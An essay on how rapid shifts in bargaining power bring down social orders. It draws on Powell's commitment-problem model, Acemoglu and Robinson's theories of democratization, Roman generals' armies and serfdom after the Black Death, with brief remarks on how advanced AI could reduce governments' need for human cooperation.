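# How Shifts in Power Bring Down Social Orders, and What Advanced AI Could Do to Ours

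## What holds a social order together, and why a fast shift in power can break it

A social order is the set of institutions and settled expectations that decide who rules, who owns what and how people resolve disputes. Medieval serfdom was part of one such order, and the elections, courts and property registers of a modern democracy are part of another. Some orders outlast dozens of rulers, while others collapse within a few years, as the French monarchy did after 1789, or even faster, as the communist governments of Eastern Europe did in 1989. Historians have blamed debt, hunger, lost wars, new ideas and incompetent kings. Economists and political scientists have added an explanation based on power. An order reflects what each group could win by force, by refusing to cooperate or by leaving, and if those prospects change quickly, a group that used to accept the order may do better by breaking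 it.

Governments have always needed people to fight, administer and pay taxes. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. If machines could do much of what governments need people for, they would make governments less dependent on their people, and this change could come quickly.

The economist Douglass North described institutions as the "rules of the game in a society", a phrase that appears in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), which explains the work of that year's laureates, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson. The laureates use the word broadly, to cover formal rules, the norms by which people interpret them, and how effectively a government enforces them. Power is the ability to get an outcome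 one wants even when others resist, a definition Stead and Hobbs adapt from the sociologist Max Weber in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. A group's bargaining power is what it can obtain because others need its cooperation or fear its resistance. Train drivers, for example, have a good deal of bargaining power even though they are unarmed.

Collapse means the rapid loss of a government's or an order's ability to make people follow its rules. A lost election is not a collapse, nor is a reform carried out by the existing authorities, even a sweeping one. The boundary is not always clear, because a government can lose control of a province or its currency while its courts still work.

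### What a government stands on

Most people rarely meet the force behind a government, but ordinary transactions depend on it. When a tenant ignores an eviction order, a bailiff comes to the door, and if the tenant bars the door, the police come too. Force costs money, so a government also needs revenue. The income tax an employer withholds from a salary helps pay for the bailiff, the police and the judge who signed the order.

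Money and weapons are useless without the cooperation of officials and soldiers. A house legally changes hands when a clerk at the land registry records the sale, and if the clerks stayed at home, no minister could make up for their absence. Heads of state, too, have historically relied on a coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, according to Stead and Hobbs. Stead and Hobbs add that ordinary people kept a stake in the system through their labour, spending, military service and part in making government work. They list these dependencies because they fear that AI could remove them.

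The remaining support, which is harder to see, is what people expect of one another. A driver goes through a green light without slowing because she expects the cross traffic to stop at red. Obedience to a government rests on similar expectations. A soldier who thinks his whole unit will follow an order to fire has a strong reason to follow it, since refusing alone may mean prison. If he comes to think that most of his comrades will refuse, he has little reason to be one of the few who obey, even if his opinion of the government hasn't changed. This is one reason an order can look solid until shortly before it fails.

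The supports of a social order depend on one another, because taxes pay soldiers and soldiers protect tax collectors. The people who provide these supports can also use them to bargain, and much of politics is that bargaining.

### The commitment problem

Fighting kills people and destroys property, so the winner gets less than the two sides could have shared beforehand, and there is usually some division that both would have preferred to the fight. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell sorts explanations of why calculating actors fail to agree on such a division into two groups. The sides may lack information, because each hides its strength or exaggerates its resolve. Or they may know everything they need to know and still fail, because neither can bind itself to keep the deal. Powell concentrated on the second group.

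In his version, two sides divide a flow of "pies", one in each period. For a king and his nobles, a pie might be a year's harvest or tax receipts. They can agree on how to divide today's pie and do so immediately, but no court or higher authority can hold them to a division of tomorrow's. Each side can also use force to lock in a share of the whole flow, but doing so destroys part of it. The share each side could lock in changes over time.

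Suppose that one side is weak today and expects to be strong tomorrow. To keep the peace, it must offer its opponent at least as much as the opponent could win by fighting now. What it can give today may not be enough, so it must also promise future benefits. But once it is strong, it will want to renegotiate. The opponent can foresee this and attacks while its odds are still good.

Branislav Slantchev, another political scientist, gives a two-period version with simple arithmetic in his lecture notes. Side A is strong today and weak tomorrow, and its opponent B is rising. The benefit is worth 1 in each period. A would win a fight today with probability p_H and a fight tomorrow with a lower probability, p_L. Fighting reduces A's payoff by c_A and B's by c_B, and the winner gets the whole benefit from then on.

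If A fights today, it expects 2p_H − c_A, its chance of winning both periods' benefit less the cost. If A keeps the peace, the most it can get today is the whole benefit, 1. Tomorrow B could fight and expect 1 − p_L − c_B, so B will accept nothing less, and A can get at most p_L + c_B. A therefore fights if 2p_H − c_A is greater than 1 + p_L + c_B. Rearranged, the condition reads:

p_H + (p_H − p_L) > 1 + c_A + c_B

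The left side contains A's present strength and the size of its coming loss, and the right side contains today's entire benefit and the costs both parties save by not fighting.

Suppose A's current chance of winning, p_H, is 0.8 and fighting costs each side 0.1. If A's chance will fall to 0.2, the left side is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, which exceeds the right side, 1.2, so A fights. If it will fall only to 0.5, the left side is 1.1 and A keeps the peace. A fights if its chance will fall below 0.4.

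In the first case, fighting gives A an expected 1.5 and B an expected 0.3, and destroys the remaining 0.2. Both would be better off if A got 1.6 and B got 0.4. To deliver that division, B would have to give A all of today's benefit and 0.6 of tomorrow's. But tomorrow B could expect 0.7 from a fight, so both sides can see that B would break the deal rather than settle for 0.4.

A's starting strength matters too. With the same costs, a side that has an even chance of winning today and expects no chance tomorrow reaches only 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so it does not fight. In this small model, the danger comes from a side that is strong now and about to lose much of its strength.

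The speed of the fall matters as well as its size. In a three-period version of the game, A again starts at 0.8 and ends at 0.2, but each side now loses 0.25 if they fight, since there is more to fight over. If A drops all the way after the first period, B can expect 2 × 0.8 − 0.25 = 1.35 from fighting over the last two periods, which leaves A at most 0.65 of them. Even with all of the first period's benefit, A gets at most 1.65 from peace, less than the 2.15 it expects from fighting at once. If A instead passes through 0.5 in the middle period, B can expect only 2 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75 from fighting then. A can get up to 1.25 from the last two periods and up to 2.25 in total, so it prefers peace even though it ends up just as weak. The slower fall gives B time to offer A a larger share while A is still strong enough to insist on it.

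Powell proves a more general result for an endless series of periods. Bargaining must break down at some point if, from one period to the next, the amount one side could secure by force grows by more than the bargaining surplus, which is everything there is to divide minus what the two sides could each secure by force. If a side's chance of winning jumps once by Δ, fighting destroys a fraction d of all benefits, and both sides care almost as much about the future as about the present, the condition simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d. For example, if fighting would destroy a fifth of all benefits, a jump of more than 0.25 in one side's chance of winning is enough to make bargaining break down. Powell had wars between states in mind, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the two sides being states.

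A later chapter, Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, implies that hard times make a breakdown more likely, because when today's benefits are small, the rising side has little to hand over at once. Access to loans or foreign aid makes a breakdown less likely, because the rising side can borrow against its better future and pay now.

The same chapter discusses civil wars, a quarter of which last a decade or more. After years of combat, each side usually knows the other's strength quite well, so ignorance of it is a poor explanation for why the fighting continues. James Fearon, whose account Powell follows, suggests that a shock leaves a government temporarily weak. The government would gladly offer the rebels lasting control over their region, but the rebels know that it will probably recover and could then take the concession back, so they keep fighting.

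### Revolutions, coups and the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson apply this reasoning within countries. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a simplified version with a ruling elite and a majority called the masses. People can invest in a productive formal sector or in a less productive informal one, where the elite can tax only part of the income. The elite cannot credibly promise to keep taxes low once people have invested, so the masses keep their assets in the informal sector. The masses can also revolt, and in this version a revolt always succeeds but destroys part of the economy.

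Suppose, for illustration, that an asset earns 1 in the formal sector and 0.8 in the informal one, and that the elite can tax away half of informal income. Under elite rule the masses keep 0.4. If a revolution would destroy 30 percent of the economy, it would leave everyone with 0.7, so the masses would revolt. Expecting this, the elite extend the vote, because under democracy they would give up what they extract but keep the full 1 on their own assets, which is more than 0.7. If a revolution would destroy 70 percent, it would leave the masses with 0.3, less than the 0.4 they already keep, so they don't revolt. The elite go on extracting, and the economy stays poorer than it could be.

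In this theory, the elite concede democracy because the masses would not believe a promise of lower taxes. Lower taxes last only as long as the threat to the elite does, whereas extending the vote to the masses changes who sets the taxes. The Academy also works out what would happen if both sides could make binding promises. In that case, the elite never extend the vote. They keep power and agree to leave the masses alone in return for a payment.

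In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson assume that chances to revolt come and go. When such chances are rare, the poor know that any concession will soon lapse, so only the vote satisfies them. If the chances come often, the elite can stay in power and redistribute, because the poor can count on the next threat to keep the concessions going. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this explains why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the nineteenth century, built a welfare state without first widening the franchise. They later amended the proposition behind this contrast in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018), and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment in *The Journal of Politics*, disputed the correction. The broad idea that a fleeting threat calls for a lasting concession does not depend on the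 proposition's exact threshold.

The rich can also threaten the poor with a coup, the illegal seizure of the state by a small group, usually from inside it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), the poor may hold power while the rich look for a chance to take it back. Powell explains the steps in *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004). In a severe downturn, a coup destroys less income than it would in good times, so the rich can threaten one. The poor would like to buy them off with low taxes, but taxes cannot go below zero, and one year without them may be worth less to the rich than a coup. The poor would have to promise low taxes for years. But normal times will probably return the next year, and once the threat fades, the poor will raise taxes again. The rich expect this, so they seize the state. Under some conditions, a country keeps switching between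 democracy and dictatorship indefinitely.

The vote works as a promise only if it is hard to withdraw. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives reasons to think it is. Once people can vote, they found parties and unions whose value depends on elections, which gives them something to defend, and an elected government has firmer control of the army. As evidence, the Academy cites a dataset in which all 27 countries that counted as democracies in 1920 were democracies in 2020. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it leaves out what happened between those two dates. Germany, a democracy in 1920, was a dictatorship by the end of 1933. An institution works as a promise only while enough people would fight for it, and their ability to do so can also change.

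The lack of binding promises can also block a reform that would make everyone richer. Reformers may offer to compensate the old elite for stepping aside, but once the elite have done so, nobody has a reason to pay them. The elite may therefore cling to an arrangement they know is inefficient.

### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson turn from single bargains to the long-run balance between a state and the society it governs. If the state is too weak, nobody enforces general rules, and people live under feuds, local strongmen or stifling custom. If it is too strong for society to check, rulers do as they like. They argue that liberty survives in the corridor between the two, where the state can enforce the law and organised citizens can restrain the state. Staying there takes effort from both sides, and as the state gains new capacities, society has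 to get better at watching it. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

In terms of the commitment problem, the corridor is the region in which the state and its citizens could each still punish the other for breaking its word. A technology that strengthened the state but not its citizens would push a country towards one edge of the corridor. A weakness of this image is that it is much easier to say afterwards that a country left the corridor than to measure beforehand how close it was to the edge.

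### What the models leave out

Acemoglu and Robinson treat all the poor as one player, although each person decides separately whether to revolt. They justify this by arguing that revolutionaries can deny a share of the spoils to anyone who stays at home. In a footnote they concede that each poor person might still stay at home because they expect the others to, but they set this difficulty aside. That is a large omission for anyone who wants to know when a regime will fall, because the soldier in the square faces the same problem. Powell goes a little way towards modelling divided groups. His state has two factions, and the one in office may choose a foreign war that hurts the country because winning would help it stay in office.

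The models also take the shift in power as given, although people often bring it about. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* reports an argument by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that if everyone could see a state arming, its rivals would deter the build-up before it began. On their account, only hidden or ambiguous build-ups lead to war. Powell raises a similar doubt about his own work. He notes that groups that see themselves weakening can put more of their resources into arms, which ought to reduce the shift, and that it is unclear what would move power so fast where institutions are weak. One possible cause is a third party changing sides. Fearon and David Laitin examined 30 civil wars, drawn at random from 139, and found that changes in foreign support often coincided with the end of the fighting.

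Ideas have no part in Acemoglu and Robinson's mechanism. They accept that changing values among European elites probably helped to widen the franchise, especially to women, but hold that fear of revolution mattered most in extending the vote to the poor. Critics have disputed the historical evidence for that judgement. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that Acemoglu and Robinson misread Earl Grey on Britain's reform of 1832. The University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* argues that before the vote widened, governments could not levy redistributive taxes on the scale the model requires.

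Powell also leaves out error, this time deliberately. He assumes full information to isolate the failure to commit, and he defends the choice with the case of 1939. Britain was at first unsure of Hitler's aims, but it went to war as its uncertainty shrank. Even so, a king who misjudges his guards' loyalty can lose his throne without any commitment problem, so an account of a real collapse has to allow for error.

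There is still fairly little evidence that the mechanism operates in the real world. The strongest statistical support Powell found comes from American state legislatures, where parties that expect to lose control make their policies harder to reverse, for instance by giving the governor power to veto single budget items. He admits that we can infer little from this about places with weak institutions, and he calls the empirical importance of shifting power "an open question".

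Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, tested a two-stage version in the laboratory. In each stage a rising player made an offer, which a declining player accepted or fought, and the odds of winning a fight moved towards the rising player between stages. Players fought less when the shift was smaller and when the rising side could bind itself, as the theory predicts. They also fought less when they could talk or met repeatedly. Talk should not matter much if only enforceable promises count, so people seem to put some trust in promises nobody can enforce. The experimenters chose the size and timing of the shift, whereas a government facing a restless army has to guess at both.

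## How Roman armies came to follow their generals

For some four centuries the Roman Republic fought its wars with citizens who served for a time and then went home. Each year voters elected two consuls to command the main armies. The Senate, a council of former office-holders, decided which war each consul would fight and how many men he could raise. In 88 BC a consul led his army against Rome itself, which no Roman general had done before except in legends about the city's early days. Others followed his example. By 27 BC one man, Augustus, controlled most of the provinces where the legions, units of about 5,000 men, were stationed.

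Long wars overseas had by then changed what soldiers needed. Spurius Ligustinus, who came from a small peasant holding near Rome, had served for 22 years around the Mediterranean by 171 BC, according to Pollock's *The Emergence of the Roman Politically Interventionist Legion in 88 BC* (2014). An infantryman earned about 120 denarii (silver coins) a year and had no right to a pension. Anything more came from a share of the plunder, which the general handed out when a campaign ended, and sometimes from a plot of conquered land. Granting land usually required a law and a politician strong enough to get it passed.

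In 107 BC the consul Gaius Marius needed men for a war in North Africa and accepted volunteers, most of them citizens too poor to be liable for ordinary service. They joined hoping for victory and loot.

Any veteran who hoped for a farm, poor or not, faced the commitment problem. The Senate could promise him one, but it would have to keep that promise after the army had dispersed, when the Senate had little to fear from him. The general Pompey dismissed his army when he came home from the East in 62 BC, and the Senate then delayed land grants to his men for over two years. They got land in 59 BC, when Julius Caesar, as consul, forced a land law through. Soldiers could reasonably conclude that a powerful general was more likely than the Senate to get them their farms.

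### Sulla's march on Rome

The quarrel of 88 BC began over how much new citizens' votes would count. Rome's Italian allies supplied at least half of its soldiers but lacked citizenship, and in 91 BC many of them revolted in the Social War (from *socii*, Latin for allies). Rome gave them citizenship, but the Senate moved to confine the new citizens to a few voting districts, where they would have little influence. Sulpicius, a tribune (an official elected by the common people), wanted to spread them across all 35 districts. Marius supported him in return for the command against Mithridates, a king in what is now northern Turkey, although that command already belonged to Lucius Cornelius Sulla, one of the year's consuls. Jack Wells describes the bargain in a chapter of Armstrong and Fronda's *Romans at War* (2020).

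Sulla's army was outside Nola, in southern Italy. Appian's *Civil Wars*, written more than two centuries later, reports that Sulla complained to his men of the insult and asked them to be ready for his orders, but did not dare to mention Rome. The men expected rich plunder in the East and feared that Marius would take other troops instead, so they told Sulla to lead them to Rome. He set out with six legions, about 35,000 men according to Mommsen's *The History of Rome*. All but one of his senior officers left him because they would not lead an army against their country.

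Their refusal did not stop the march, because each legion's 60 centurions, many of whom had risen from the ranks, could lead it without the aristocrats above them. In Plutarch's *Life of Sulla*, Senate envoys tell Sulla that he has been voted all his rights, and he agrees to halt. Appian adds that he set off again as soon as they turned back. In Rome, residents threw missiles from the roofs until he threatened to burn their houses. Marius had only hastily armed men, and no slaves joined him when he offered them freedom for doing so. Only Sulla's own soldiers could have stopped him, by refusing to follow. He needed thousands of them to agree, and a leader with AI systems loyal to him alone would not need that agreement.

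Appian says the soldiers agreed because they wanted plunder. Pollock accepts that this mattered but objects that Roman soldiers had always expected plunder and had never before marched on Rome for it. He thinks the Social War had hardened them, since they had just fought Italians who used the same weapons and had once served beside them. Political killings had also been common in Rome for decades. It was also unclear who spoke for the state, since Sulla was a lawful consul while Marius held no office. Pollock cites the Roman writer Valerius Maximus, who says this was why the soldiers killed an officer Marius sent to take over the army.

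Pollock contrasts Sulla with Scipio Africanus, the conqueror of Hannibal, who retired to a small coastal town in 184 BC after his rivals pursued him with prosecutions. The contrast proves less than it seems to, because Scipio had no army at the time, while Sulla had one and was about to lose it. Sulla's opponents had nearly killed him in the streets of Rome, and once he gave up his legions, he would have had only their word for his safety. He was in the dangerous position that Powell's model describes, strong for the moment but about to become weak.

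After taking the city, Sulla required the Senate to consider any proposal before it went to the people, gave the better-off control of the voting, and sent his army away to Capua. But these measures did nothing about the soldiers' ties to their generals. When the people gave the other consul, Quintus Pompeius, an army that Gnaeus Pompeius commanded, a crowd in the camp killed Quintus the day after he took over, and Gnaeus resumed his command. Lee Brice, in the volume that Armstrong and Fronda edited, suspects that Gnaeus had arranged the murder with his officers. Appian reports that Sulla, before he came back from his war in the East, told envoys from the Senate that his devoted army could give them better security than they could give him.

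### Caesar crosses the Rubicon

By the end of 50 BC Caesar had spent nine years conquering Gaul, roughly modern France, and Pompey had become his rival. The Senate voted 370 to 22 that both men should give up their commands. Caesar had already proposed this, but neither man trusted the other to disarm, and one of the consuls ignored the vote and asked Pompey to defend Italy. In January 49 BC the Senate ordered Caesar to dismiss his army or become a public enemy. Once out of office, he could have been prosecuted, although historians dispute how much this worried him. Instead he crossed the Rubicon, the small river that marked the border of Italy, with one legion.

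The biographer Suetonius reports that Caesar permanently doubled the legions' pay, gave the men extra grain, and sometimes gave each of them a captive as a slave. Later pay fits the claim fairly well. A legionary earned 225 denarii a year under Augustus, up from 120 a century and a half earlier. If Suetonius is right, Caesar, a provincial governor, set the pay of the Republic's soldiers on his own authority, and the soldiers knew the raise came from him.

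Caesar's most senior lieutenant, Titus Labienus, went over to Pompey, but Caesar's march continued, as Sulla's had after his officers left. If the legion at the Rubicon had refused to follow him, Caesar would have been stranded, at least until other legions could arrive from Gaul. The Senate also had soldiers in Italy in 49 BC, and it needed them to fight. But at Corfinium, east of Rome, they seized their commander, Domitius Ahenobarbus, and handed him over to Caesar, who took the soldiers into his army. Pompey withdrew to Greece.

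Yet generals could not always count on their soldiers. Caesar's men mutinied later in the same year and again in 47 BC. Brice counts 76 reported cases of indiscipline in Roman armies between 91 and 30 BC, including 24 mutinies connected with the civil wars. Mutineers killed four commanders between 89 and 80 BC. Brice grants that the richer sources for this period may inflate the count, but he thinks indiscipline did increase. He traces most cases to ordinary military grievances, such as harsh discipline or distrust of a commander, and notes that offenders usually went unpunished because every side needed men. Bargaining power had passed to the soldiers as much as to the generals, who had to keep earning their support.

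### Did Marius cause it?

An older account, which owes much to the historian Emilio Gabba, traces soldiers' loyalty to their generals to Marius's recruitment of volunteers. Gauthier notes in *Financing War in the Roman Republic 201 BCE-14 CE* (2015) that for decades most scholars believed Rome had run short of citizens with enough property to serve. On this view, Marius solved the shortage in 107 BC by opening the legions to the poor, and the army came to consist of volunteers without property who depended on their generals for a living and followed them against the state.

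Bret Devereaux, a historian of the Roman army, rejects this story in *The Marian Reforms Weren't a Thing* (2023), a post on his blog ACOUP. Generals had called for volunteers before when the Senate denied them troops, as Scipio Africanus did in 205 BC and Scipio Aemilianus in 134. The poor already served in the fleet, and in the legions in emergencies. Marius did not make a habit of calling for volunteers. For his next war he took over an army that his predecessor had raised in the normal way, and conscription continued for decades. Sharing out plunder and settling Romans on conquered land were also old customs.

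François Cadiou goes further in *L'armée imaginaire* (2018). He finds very little evidence for volunteers in the first century BC outside the private armies that men without office raised in a few crises. Many soldiers owned property and some took slaves on campaign, and the complaints that soldiers were poor come from aristocrats who looked down on nearly everyone. The reviewer in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review thinks Cadiou has refuted the old account but not yet replaced it, and finds him least convincing where he plays down how much veterans wanted land.

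Gauthier places the turning point in the Social War and gives a financial reason. Before the war, the allies paid their own contingents. Rome spent about 518,000 denarii a year on infantry pay for one of its own legions, and nothing on pay for the allied infantry, who might be twice as numerous. Once the allies were citizens, the same force made up three Roman legions, and its pay cost over 1.5 million. Citizens had paid no war tax since 167 BC, so the new ones brought in little extra revenue. In 88 BC Sulla had to sell sacred property worth 9,000 pounds of gold to pay for the war against Mithridates. Gauthier uses these figures to explain why Rome hired more foreign troops, but they also suggest that the state was poorly placed to promise its soldiers anything when they retired.

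If these historians are right, one version of the power explanation fails, because the Republic did not fall to an army of paupers created by a single consul. The argument that soldiers depended on their generals still holds, since a conscripted farmer could want plunder and land as much as a volunteer who owned nothing. The timing also fits better, because Sulla marched on Rome nineteen years after Marius enrolled his volunteers, but just after the Social War had put large, experienced armies within reach of the city. It remains uncertain how much each motive mattered to the soldiers, whose own accounts, as Pollock admits, are mostly missing from the record.

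The usual competing explanation is rivalry among aristocrats, which accounts for why Sulla and Marius, or Caesar and Pompey, wanted to fight. But aristocratic rivalry was fierce in Scipio's day too, and it ended in trials and retirement. Rivalry became far more dangerous once a loser could appeal to an army, and each success encouraged the next attempt. Cicero recorded Pompey asking, "If Sulla could do it, why can't I?"

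The Senate's reluctance to share citizenship and land provided the occasion for the quarrel and also gave soldiers a reason to follow their generals. The Senate brought on the Social War by withholding citizenship, then gave Sulpicius his cause by diluting the new citizens' votes. Land had divided Romans since 133 BC, when senators and their followers killed the tribune Tiberius Gracchus, who had tried to distribute public land to poorer citizens. Had the Senate routinely granted land to veterans, they would have had less reason to care whether their general kept his command. The explanation from power therefore includes the Senate's failure over land, which made a general's promise worth more to soldiers than the state's.

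### The military treasury

Caesar's heir Octavian defeated his last rival, Mark Antony, in 31 BC and was left with about 60 legions. During the wars he had paid veterans with land he took from Italian owners and with the property of political enemies. He could not keep doing this forever, and soldiers who had received nothing might follow another general. He disbanded many legions, stationed the rest in the provinces, and forbade governors to raise troops or money without permission. In 27 BC he took the name Augustus, and he later fixed the length of service and the reward at discharge.

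In AD 6 he created a military treasury, the *aerarium militare*, to pay those rewards. He wrote in his own record of his reign that he put in 170 million sesterces. The rest came from a 5 percent tax on inheritances, with exemptions for close relatives and the poor, and a 1 percent tax on sales at auction. A legionary received 12,000 sesterces on discharge, more than 13 years' pay. At that rate Augustus's gift would have covered only about 14,000 men, fewer than three legions, so the fund depended on the taxes. As Devereaux points out on ACOUP, a regular tax had replaced a general's promise to win and share the spoils.

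The money was tight from the start, and the army saved by keeping soldiers past their term of service. When Augustus died in AD 14, legions on the Danube and the Rhine mutinied. In the historian Tacitus's account, they complained of serving 30 or 40 years and then receiving a patch of swamp or hillside as their farm. The Rhine legions offered to make their commander, Germanicus, emperor, but he refused. In AD 42, Scribonianus, the governor of Dalmatia, on the eastern shore of the Adriatic, called on his legions to revolt and promised to restore the Republic, but they deserted him within five days.

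For almost a century after Antony's defeat, no general took Rome by force. The emperor controlled both the treasury and the legions, so soldiers who had once followed competing generals now followed him, and the Senate never regained control of them. After Nero lost the throne in AD 68 without an heir, the imperial guard in Rome and the armies in Spain, on the Rhine and in the East each backed their own candidate, and Rome had four new emperors in about eighteen months.

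## Serfdom after the Black Death

In the fourteenth century, many European peasants gained bargaining power because plague had killed so many of their neighbours. A large share of these peasants were serfs, who held a plot of land from a lord and could not lawfully leave without his permission. In return for the land, they worked the lord's own fields for part of the week and paid him customary rents. According to Brenner's *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe* (1976), a lord could often also impose extra levies and fines and restrict how a tenant used, transferred or inherited land. Custom fixed the regular payments in theory, but lords and tenants fought over them constantly.

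The Black Death, an outbreak of bubonic plague, crossed Europe between 1347 and 1351. *Pandemics and Political Development* (Gingerich and Vogler, 2021) reports estimates that it killed 30 to 60 percent of the population. Losses varied widely from place to place. Bremen lost between half and two-thirds of its people, and Nuremberg lost about a tenth.

The plague left fields, ploughs and mills intact, but far fewer people to work the same land. A lord whose tenants had died could lose his harvest unless he attracted workers from a neighbouring estate. Serfs who ran away still risked punishment, but they could now expect better pay or a vacant farm elsewhere. Lords had to offer more to the serfs they wanted to keep, or spend more on catching those who left.

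### England from the plague to the revolt of 1381

The plague reached England in 1348. In June 1349 Edward III and his council tried to stop wages from rising by issuing the Ordinance of Labourers. Able-bodied men and women under 60 who had no trade and too little land to support themselves now had to work for whoever wanted them, at the wages customary before the plague. Workers who left before their term ended could go to prison, and employers could not lawfully pay more than the old rates. In 1351 Parliament complained that workers were ignoring the ordinance and passed the Statute of Labourers, which set maximum pay for particular jobs, such as a penny a day for haymaking. Special justices fined thousands of people for breaking the statute.

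The law was in effect an agreement among employers not to outbid one another. Each landowner gained if the others kept to it, but he gained more if he quietly paid extra when his own crop was ripe. Many did, sometimes in meals or grain that their accounts did not record as wages.

For the first quarter-century after the plague, high food prices offset much of what workers gained. Grain became cheaper from the mid-1370s, and by the 1450s a labourer's daily wage bought roughly twice as much as on the eve of the plague, according to long-run series such as the economic historian Gregory Clark's. Historians dispute how much richer this made people, because income also depends on the number of days worked. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, who collected the pay of men hired by the year, argue that the usual method assumes too many working days for the Middle Ages and so exaggerates incomes. If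 the daily wage doubled while a labourer's working year fell from 200 days to 150, his income rose by half. On the other hand, wages can understate income because some payments went unrecorded and, as the historian John Hatcher notes, many families lived partly off their own land. The daily wage is still a fair guide to what a runaway serf could hope to earn, which is what mattered to his lord.

By 1381 the government had also imposed a poll tax of a shilling a head, several days' pay for a labourer and three times the rate of 1377. Rebels from Essex and Kent entered London in June and killed the king's chancellor and treasurer. On 14 June Richard II, who was 14, met a crowd of rebels at Mile End and promised to end serfdom and limit rents to fourpence an acre. His clerks began writing out charters of freedom. The next day the mayor of London and his companions killed the rebel leader, Wat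 Tyler, and the crowds went home. The king revoked the charters on 2 July, and Parliament later approved the revocation.

This was a commitment problem, because Richard needed the rebels to leave London but had no reason to keep his word once they had left. Tenants kept their bargaining power even after the rebels lost theirs, because the plague returned in 1361 and repeatedly afterwards, and England still had far fewer people in 1500 than in 1347. They moved away, refused labour services or declined to take vacant holdings on the old terms, and one lord after another accepted money rents instead. By 1500 few serfs remained, although no statute had ever abolished serfdom. This part of the social order dissolved slowly, but the order did not collapse, since the monarchy and the great estates survived.

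### Serfdom tightens in the east

In much of Europe east of the river Elbe, lords tightened their hold on peasants during the same centuries and afterwards. After German and Danish crusaders conquered Estonia in the thirteenth century, peasants there at first kept their land and their right to move, and each household owed about two days' labour a week. *Contagious Coercion* (Raster, 2023) describes how they lost both in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, and how the law confirmed their serfdom in the seventeenth. Serfdom lasted until 1816 in northern Estonia and 1819 in the south.

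Serfdom came to Russia later. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, notes that Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. Moscow spent 50 of the 103 years from 1492 to 1595 at war with Poland-Lithuania or Sweden. It could not pay its soldiers out of taxes, so it gave them estates with peasants to support them. But many peasants left for the newly conquered lands along the Volga, and others moved to the estates of magnates, who offered them privileges and protection. The soldiers pressed the government to stop peasants from moving, and it gradually did. The magnates had gained from free movement, but Ivan the Terrible and the civil wars after 1598 broke much of their power.

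### Postan, Brenner and Domar

M. M. Postan, a historian of the medieval English economy, explained the decline of serfdom by supply and demand. When people were plentiful in the thirteenth century, peasants competed for land and accepted heavier obligations to get it. When people became scarce, lords competed for tenants by lowering rents and giving up control over tenants' lives. By this explanation, serfdom should weaken wherever labour becomes scarce, as it did in England but not in Estonia or Russia.

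Brenner centred his attack on that mismatch. He argued that population could not be the main cause, because similar changes in population had led to very different results in different parts of Europe. In his view, the results depended on class power, meaning how far lords could take part of the peasants' product by force and how far peasants could stop them. He argued that western peasants had built strong village communities through long struggles over rents and common land. In the east, lords had often directed the settlement of new land, and a whole village might answer to one lord, so villagers had less experience of resisting together. Postan and the French historian Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie both replied to the essay (Understanding Society, *The Brenner Debate Revisited*, 2010).

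Brenner's theory predicts that a fall in population will free peasants where they are well organised and leave them exposed where they are not. The argument becomes circular if the only evidence that peasants were strong is that they won. Historians can test the theory only if they can measure how strong villages were before the outcome, for example by how many lords each village had or whether it elected its own officers.

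The economist Domar reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Postan's. He argued that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can never all exist together. Suppose a family can grow ten sacks of grain on free land. To hire the family, a landowner must offer about ten sacks, which is roughly what they will produce for him, so he has nothing left to live on. If the government forbids peasants to move and a family can survive on five sacks, he can take the other five. Scarce labour therefore gives landowners a reason to want serfs, but they need the government's help to get them. Without that help, free land produces free farmers, as it did in the American North.

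The argument also works in reverse. Once people are so numerous that a free worker earns little more than it costs to keep a slave, owning people becomes pointless, and "they become free provided they stay poor". Advanced AI might lower the value of human labour, which could likewise remove the motive for coercion without making workers better off.

Domar admitted that his hypothesis was "of little value" in explaining England after 1348, where labour grew scarce and serfdom did not return. He suggested a political explanation instead. The plague had not emptied every estate equally, so lords who had lost most of their tenants would have welcomed peasants who were free to move, while those who had lost few would have wanted to stop them. This division kept the lords from pressing the government effectively, and Domar thought Richard II's labour laws were halfhearted. He also considered whether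 lords had switched to sheep, which need much land and few workers, but the wool figures he found did not support the idea.

### When scarcity raises coercion and when it lowers it

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model that contains both Postan's effect and Domar's. An employer chooses how much to spend on coercion, which they call "guns" and which includes guards, confiscated documents and friendly courts. He also offers the worker a contract, with pay or punishment depending on the result. A worker who refuses gets what he could earn elsewhere, minus the harm the employer can do him before he escapes. If he could earn 10 elsewhere and the harm would be 4, he will accept any offer worth at least 6.

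In the model, employers who want more effort also use more coercion. To get effort, an employer has to reward good results, and workers who try harder produce good results more often. Threats let him pay less for each good result, so they save him the most money when he wants the most effort.

Scarce labour then has two opposing effects on coercion. With fewer workers, less grain reaches the market and its price rises, so each worker's effort is worth more and employers gain more from coercion. But scarcity also raises what workers could earn elsewhere, such as in a town. This makes effort more expensive to obtain, so employers ask for less of it and coerce less. Coercion rises overall only if scarcity directly raises the price of output by more than it raises workers' alternatives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this answers Brenner's objection, because the fall in population in eastern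 Europe probably raised grain prices more than it improved peasants' alternatives.

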